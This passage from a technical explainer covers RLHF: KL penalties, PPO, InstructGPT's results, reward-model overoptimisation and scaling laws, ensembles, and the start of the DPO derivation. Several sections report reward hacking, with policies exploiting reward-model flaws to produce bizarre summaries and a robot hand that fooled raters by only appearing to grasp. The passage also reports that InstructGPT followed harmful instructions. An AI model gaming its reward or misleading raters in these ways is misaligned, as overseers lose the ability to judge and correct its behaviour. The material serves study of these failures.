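| Ramaphosa | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.5 − 0.002 = 1.498 |

The log ratios add up to 1.60, so the penalty is 0.02 × 1.60 = 0.032 and the penalised reward is 1.468. The second token slightly reduces the penalty because the policy has become less likely to produce it. The penalty for a whole response can also be negative, which raises the reward, but the average penalty over all the policy's responses can't be negative.

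A penalty of 0.032 hardly matters here, but the penalty grows with length. If a response has 200 tokens and the policy makes each one 28% more probable than the reference model does, the log ratios add up to about 50 and the penalty is 1. A score gap of 1 corresponds to one response being preferred 73% of the time, so even a modest preference for a new way of writing can offset the penalty for a large move away from the reference model.

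According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style. For InstructGPT, people rated the results best when $\beta$ was about 0.01 to 0.02. Values of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, with 0 presumably failing because nothing stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

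### How PPO changes the policy

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round of the InstructGPT version, the policy generates 512 responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes good tokens more probable and bad ones less probable. Training ran for 500 rounds and covered 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt.

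The algorithm first has to determine which tokens were good. A reward of 1.468 is hard to interpret on its own, because it is low for an easy factual question where the policy usually earns 2, but high for a difficult request where it usually earns −1. PPO therefore trains another network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward from the prompt and the response so far. In its simplest form, a token's advantage is the reward that actually followed minus the value function's prediction.

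Suppose the value function predicts 0.90 after "It is". The rewards for the remaining two tokens add up to −0.014 + 1.498 = 1.484, so the advantage of choosing "Cyril" is about 0.58, and training makes that token more probable. If the policy had written "Jacob" and received a reward of −0.5, the advantage would have been −1.4. Ouyang and colleagues used a refined estimate that also accounts for how the prediction changes from token to token.

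Subtracting the prediction also removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in the scores for each prompt. If the reward model happens to give every sonnet 3 points more than every piece of tax advice, the value function learns to predict those 3 points and they cancel out of the advantage.

The algorithm must then decide how far to move. An advantage is an estimate based on a few samples, and it describes the policy that wrote the responses. After a large update, it may no longer apply. PPO limits the movement by clipping. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response, and $A_t$ its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

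$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. For "Cyril", with an advantage of 0.58, the expression rises from 0.58 to 0.70 as the ratio goes from 1 to 1.2. Beyond that it is flat, so the algorithm gains nothing by raising the token's probability from 0.80 to more than 0.96. For a token with a negative advantage, the gain stops once the ratio has fallen to 0.8.

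Taking the minimum handles tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose an update aimed at other tokens makes a bad token 50% more probable. With clipping alone, the expression would not change with the ratio here either, so nothing would correct the error. If the token's advantage is −0.5, the unclipped value is −0.75 and the clipped value is −0.60. The minimum is −0.75, which still changes with the ratio, so the algorithm pushes the probability back down.

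Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping compares the policy with itself at the start of the current round, so small changes can still add up to a large one over 500 rounds, whereas the KL penalty always compares it with the reference model.

PPO runs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues found that the value function should not share parameters with the policy, because its early updates could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT, the four networks have about 362 billion parameters in total. SFT and PPO for that model together still took under 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, not counting the reward model, the trial runs or the labellers' time.

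### What the labellers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which is the same size as GPT-3, to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

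Part of GPT-3's problem was that it didn't recognise instructions. A user can partly fix this by putting a few examples of instructions and good responses before the prompt. Two of the researchers spent an hour each competing to find the examples that gave GPT-3's responses the highest reward-model score. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with these examples 71% of the time.

InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a 175-billion-parameter model trained with SFT only, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the result either. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the second and third steps are worth doing. GPT-3 models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions, did slightly worse than the SFT model. These collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and questions with short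 answers. Only about 18% of customers' prompts were of that kind, while 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

Judges who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the policy had not simply learned to please the people who produced its training data. Results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, so InstructGPT's advantage does not seem to have come from testing it on prompts written for its earlier versions.

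InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. In tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, such as summarising a document, it added invented details 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

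When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction there was no difference, and when the researchers asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was the more toxic of the two. During training, the researchers had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, and the model learned to follow even harmful instructions, including requests for shoplifting tips.

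InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on social bias. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly each model divides its probability between them. Scores range from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split. GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737 on the first of two such tests, and they scored 0.410 and 0.413 on the second. With the instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on both tests (0.696 against 0.796, and 0.243 against 0.362), which counts as more bias. The measure is crude because a model that has become more certain about everything will also score lower.

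Some new faults probably came from the labels. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that too many factors were involved to predict the outcome. The researchers had instructed labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. The model also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories.

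### The alignment tax

The first models trained with PPO got worse on several standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, meaning the ability a model loses when it is trained to do what people want. They worried that a high tax would encourage developers to use more capable models without such training. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. F1 and BLEU measure overlap with reference answers, and higher is better.

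| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO without the pretraining term | PPO with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, completing everyday scenes (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Imitating demonstrations already lowers scores on three of the four benchmarks. PPO then lowers reading comprehension and translation scores much more steeply. Adding the pretraining term recovers most of this loss and raises the HellaSwag score above the original model's. The recovery is less complete when the prompt contains no examples, with SQuADv2 at 59.9 compared with GPT-3's 64.3. In an experiment with the smallest model, some of the losses returned when training lasted twice as long.

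Simply raising $\beta$ to hold the policy closer to where it started did not remove the regressions. The researchers tried values up to 2.0, a hundred times the usual setting, on the smallest model, and the reward fell sharply. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model did not help. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts don't require, such as translating a French newspaper. The pretraining text covers these abilities directly.

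Labellers liked the models about equally with and without the pretraining term. Adding the term doubled the training time but made training more stable. Without it, every run of the two smaller models above a certain learning rate diverged. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists instability and the amount of tuning required among RLHF's general limitations.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

Language models have the same problem as the Pong agent that never tried to score. The reward model is trained on responses from an early policy but has to score responses from a better one. *RLHF Deciphered* adds that the early responses were mostly mediocre, so the scores are least reliable for high-scoring responses, which the policy produces more often as it improves.

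The remedy is to collect new comparisons from the improved policy. Ziegler and colleagues did this continuously for their summaries, retraining the reward model 19 times in a single run. It helped with summaries but not with style, and the process was hard to operate. A bug in any component stopped the whole system, and by the time the researchers had identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's labels. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from SFT models, with some from PPO policies.

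In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) made repeated collection of human comparisons central to their method, which they called iterated online RLHF. They had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policy, added these comparisons to the older data, trained a new reward model on the combined set, used it to train a new policy, and repeated the cycle. They served several versions of the policy at once, including snapshots from different stages of training, so that the new comparisons would cover different kinds of answers.

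Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policy to an earlier one trained on data from a single round of collection, as measured by Elo, the chess rating system. However, the newer policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues then compared two further runs, and crowdworkers again preferred the policy whose data included the iterated comparisons.

Collecting comparisons more often brings larger improvements, according to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), but the computation required grows quickly. In the standard version, every cycle restarts from the initial models and trains on all the comparisons so far, so splitting the collection into ten cycles means processing 5.5 times as much data as training once at the end. The paper's proposed algorithm avoids this by updating the existing reward model and policy slightly with each new batch of choices.

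### What RLHF does in 2025 and 2026

For InstructGPT, RLHF was the last and most important stage. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after pretraining. SFT teaches the model the format of questions and answers, preference training shapes its style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves its mathematics and code.

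The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, began with SFT on about a million examples, compared with fewer than 13,000 for InstructGPT. Other language models wrote most of the Tülu 3 examples. The developers then trained the model on about a million preference pairs of responses, and finished with verifiable rewards on only about 10,000 prompts. According to Lambert, the preference stage did most to make the model a better conversationalist, although it improved other skills too.

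Verifiable rewards played a much larger role in training DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model released in early 2025. After a small amount of SFT, its developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores stopped improving. They then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 filtered responses, a quarter of which answered general requests. They used reward models trained on preferences only in the last stage, alongside more reasoning problems.

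By 2026 several developers were training separate copies of a model as specialists in different domains, each with its own SFT and extensive reinforcement learning. They then trained a single final model to learn from all the specialists. Lambert counts nine such specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Recipes differ widely. GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before its specialists are combined into one model.

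Comparisons also increasingly come from models rather than people. Lambert estimates that a serious set of human preference data costs between $100,000 and $1 million, which most open projects can't afford. Many of them have used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. The training procedure is the same whether a person or a model supplies the label. But a model's label imitates human judgement, so somebody still has to check that the two agree.

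Preference training remains useful for tasks that have no checkable answer. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. The model could bluntly tell the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, or it could acknowledge the stress and then suggest one run-through and a couple of points to remember. Both replies give sensible advice, so comparing them mainly teaches the model tone. Companies now also use preference training to give a model a character that suits their product.

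Lambert reports that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of post-training, but their developers have not published their full methods. Outsiders therefore don't know what share of the comparisons used to train those models still comes from human raters.

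## What goes wrong when a learned reward is optimised too hard

RLHF needs a KL penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when a policy is optimised harder against a reward model. They trained several summarising policies on the same reward model, with KL penalties of different sizes, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the labellers' ratings fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until its predictions were anti-correlated with the labellers' choices.

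The final policies had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from the reference model. At 250, the summaries had become bizarre. When a Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate and a saved password followed the same template, with "stubbornly" near the start, a row of question marks in the middle and a misspelt plea for help at the end. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

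The plea for help may come from a small flaw that Stiennon and colleagues found in another test. They added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the question about two-thirds of the time. This preference does little harm when the model scores ordinary summaries, but a policy trained against the model for long enough can learn to end almost every summary with the question.

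### How it differs from overfitting

A reward model overfits when it predicts the comparisons it was trained on better than new ones of the same kind, which a test on held-out comparisons reveals. Even a reward model that did well on such a test can be overoptimised, meaning that the learned reward keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls. This happens because training favours high-scoring responses, which shifts the policy towards those that the reward model overrates.

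Suppose one response in 10,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. This error will hardly affect the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. If a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, they will pick nonsense about once in 600 attempts. With 10,000 samples, they will pick it 63% of the time.

Over-optimising a learned reward is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is hard to avoid entirely. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a proof that, if all possible policies are allowed, some change of policy will raise one reward function while lowering another, except in trivial cases such as when one of them is constant. Developers therefore need to know how far they can optimise before quality falls.

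### Measuring optimisation with best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. No training takes place, but the procedure still defines a new policy, and increasing $n$ moves it further from the original. Its KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

If a share $u$ of the original model's responses score lower than a given response, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n selects, which works out to the formula above.

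For $n = 128$, the logarithm is 4.85 and the fraction is 0.99, so the divergence is about 3.86. Each further doubling of $n$ adds about 0.7, and the divergence reaches only 10 even at $n = 60{,}000$.

The calculation assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula in general gives an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has only two possible responses and gives each a probability of 0.5, best-of-128 almost always returns the better one. The formula gives a divergence of 3.86, but the true value is 0.69. For long responses, which rarely repeat, the formula should be much closer.

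Divergence from the reference model is not comparable across methods. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward, labellers found them about equally good, but the PPO policies had diverged further.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

Measuring the decline precisely would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n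 or PPO, and tracked the policy's gold score.

They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. The earlier shift from 0.5 to 0.6 gave a divergence of about 0.02, and a shift twice as large gives about 0.08. With the original policy's average score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

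$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation improves the gold score at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to zero, because its slope becomes infinite there.

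For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and an $n$ of about 150. At $d = 4$ the gain is back to zero. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 16.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, and it still predicted the gold scores well.

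Gao and colleagues suggest that the two coefficients reflect different kinds of error. If the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, a response with a proxy score 2 points above average can be expected to have a gold score only 1 point above average, because noise accounts for half of its lead. This noise makes optimisation less effective but never makes the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, for which a high proxy score no longer indicates a good response.

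For both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies reached a higher peak. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size.

More data also improved every proxy, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, and the coefficients did not follow a clean pattern. With fewer comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

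The only two policy sizes tested, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score. This result may not hold for much stronger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also cites work in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones.

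The averages are smooth, but results for a single prompt are not. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n selected using a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
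| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scores a tornado above the correct answer. The gold model ranks those two correctly, but it wrongly scores the pothole above the sponge. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy strays from another imperfect reward model. Gao and colleagues also warn that the reward models' errors may be correlated, in which case real labellers would probably judge the optimised responses to be worse than the gold model's scores indicate.

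### How much more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues left open how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose that it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence the developer allows. Whichever of $\log M$ and $K$ is smaller sets the limit.

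Their argument uses a simple model in which each possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. For each prompt, a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the responses is relevant. The starting policy chooses responses independently of their rewards, so its choices are average. The question is how far above average a policy can get with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$.

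One half of the proof ignores the data and looks only at the budget. High rewards are rare under the starting policy, and a policy that stays close to it cannot choose them much more often. A standard inequality makes this precise: for any positive number $t$, the gain is at most

$$\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\,s^2}{2}$$

The bound is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$. This limit would apply even to a policy chosen using the exact rewards, and it matches the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw at first.

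The other half uses only the data, not the budget. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant responses in the data. The highest of many draws from a normal distribution rises very slowly with the number of draws, and the gain is at most $s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

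Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to these limits. A million comparisons, for instance, are enough to compare every pair among 1,414 responses once and learn their complete order. For large datasets and budgets, the resulting gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper bound. The same holds when labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, because ranking responses by their share of wins still gives nearly the right order, though it may take more comparisons.

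Collecting more comparisons raises the ceiling only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, and so multiplies the ceiling by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. Doubling the ceiling would take a trillion comparisons. The KL budget should grow in proportion to $\log M$, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million justifies only about twice the budget. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

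Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, varied the strength of optimisation and recorded the highest average gold score. They optimised with best-of-n and by reweighting the sampled responses to imitate KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

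For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still explained about 95%.

The results are good evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve based on plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The square root fit the larger proxies statistically significantly better when the labels were noiseless, but the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. The fitted curves also have a free starting level, so the factor of 1.4 applies to the theoretical ceiling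 and not necessarily to the measured gains.

The theory also omits an important property of real reward models, which is that they generalise from features that responses share. It treats every response's reward as independent, so a comparison of two poems gives no information about a third. The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed either, and the experiments didn't use human labels or train a policy. The law fits anyway, which is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that it holds in a full RLHF run.

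### Does the KL penalty solve the problem?

The KL penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model can score reliably, but it doesn't correct the reward model. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. Adding one didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

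The penalty restrains good changes as well as bad ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. With a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation but noticeably reduced the final gold score.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

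If reward models make different mistakes, comparing their scores can show which responses to distrust. Christiano and colleagues had already averaged three reward models for their robots and games. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They tested three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two are pessimistic because they lower a response's reward when the models' scores differ.

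Suppose four of the five reward models give one response a score of 1 and the fifth, which is faulty, gives it 6, while all five give another response 1.5. Averaging ranks the first response higher, 2 against 1.5, because of the faulty model's score. Both pessimistic rules rank the second response higher. Taking the lowest score gives 1 for the first response and 1.5 for the second, while subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 0 and 1.5.

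In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation with either pessimistic rule. Using the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented the remaining overoptimisation without notably reducing performance.

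Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Reward models of the same size had almost identical accuracy on held-out data, but when two from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more alike and overrated one another's choices.

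Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model. But some faults remained with every ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats, and summaries became too short or too long depending on the task. The reward models had all learned the same errors, so there was no disagreement between them to penalise.

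This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and reward models can respond differently to random errors. If human labels consistently favour a certain format, every reward model will learn to favour it.

Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times to build the better kind of ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs, such as using one network with several output layers, or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Adding a small set of trainable parameters for each member seems to work better than adding only an output layer. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these cheaper designs have all used a single pretraining run, so their members are likely to share more errors.

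Pessimism can't replace data either. The upper bound of Aouad and colleagues holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so within their model, an ensemble can bring the result closer to the bound but can't raise the bound.

### Fresh labels

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy addresses the problem more directly. Stiennon and colleagues trained four successive versions of their reward model. The data for the fourth included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies optimised against the third, so labellers could mark down flaws that the third version had rewarded.

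Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The extra gain is $\beta d\log k$, so ten rounds add $2.3\,\beta d$ and a hundred rounds add twice that. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. A later study of repeated RLHF by Wolf and colleagues fits the general pattern. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that retraining the reward model on updated feedback slowed overoptimisation, but that the improvement shrank with each round.

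The ceiling Aouad and colleagues derived may not apply here. Their proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, but a policy that has already improved supplies pairs of better responses. They list this kind of adaptive collection as an open problem.

Fresh labels help only if raters can recognise the fault. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters approved, so their labels were wrong, and more labels from the same people, watching from the same angle, would have reinforced the trick.

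## How direct preference optimisation removes the reward model

RLHF trains twice: once to fit a reward model to the comparisons, and again to turn the reward model's scores into a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the second problem has an exact solution on paper, and that this solution makes it possible to fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Their argument has two premises, both of which RLHF shares:

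1. For each prompt $x$, the best policy is the one that maximises the KL-regularised objective, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.
2. Raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, $P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$.

Four steps lead from these premises to a loss on the policy.

### Step 1: the best policy has a formula

Whatever the reward function, the policy that maximises the objective is

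$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1.

In the earlier example with only two responses, the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5, and the rewards were 1 for A and 0 for B. With $\beta$ at 2, the penalty for moving A's probability to 0.9 was larger than the gain in reward. In the formula, the factors are $e^{0.5}\approx 1.65$ for A and 1 for B, so $Z$ is about 1.32 and the best policy gives A a probability of 0.622. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor for A is about 22,000 and its probability rises above 99.99%. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains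 that the policy approaches the reference model as $\beta$ grows and concentrates on the responses with the highest reward as $\beta$ approaches zero.

The formula is older than DPO, and its proof is short. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective for one prompt into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

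The last equality holds because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ equals $Z(x)\,\pi_r$. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi=\pi_r$.

Nobody can calculate this policy directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore uses PPO to approach the best policy by trial and error.

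### Step 2: the policy reveals the reward

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

A response's reward is the sum of two terms. The first measures how much more probable the best policy makes the response than the reference model does, and the second is the same for every response to the prompt. In the example with $\beta$ at 2, the first term is $2\ln(0.622/0.5)\approx 0.44$ for A and $-0.56$ for B. The second term is 0.56, and adding it gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

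The first part is the implicit reward. RLHF subtracts this same expression from each response's score as a penalty. For the best policy, the reward minus the penalty is 0.56 for both A and B, so shifting probability from one to the other would gain nothing.

### Step 3: the impossible sum cancels

The gap between two rewards for the same prompt is

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

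The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. In the example, $0.44-(-0.56)$ gives the correct gap of 1. Since the Bradley–Terry model depends only on this gap, we don't have to calculate $Z(x)$.

Comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an arbitrary constant. This is useful here because the comparisons don't depend on the part of the reward that nobody can calculate.

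### Step 4: the comparisons train the policy

The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

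The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. Liu, Shi and Sun describe DPO as maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting a reward model is also maximum likelihood estimation, but DPO fits the language model itself, so no reinforcement learning has to follow.

The derivation also works for rankings of several responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, assumes that a rater picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the best of the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The factor that depends only on the prompt multiplies both the numerator and denominator of each probability, so it cancels, as it does for pairs.

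### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has changed the probabilities of two short responses as follows:

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.002 | 0.003 | 1.5 | 0.1 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 |
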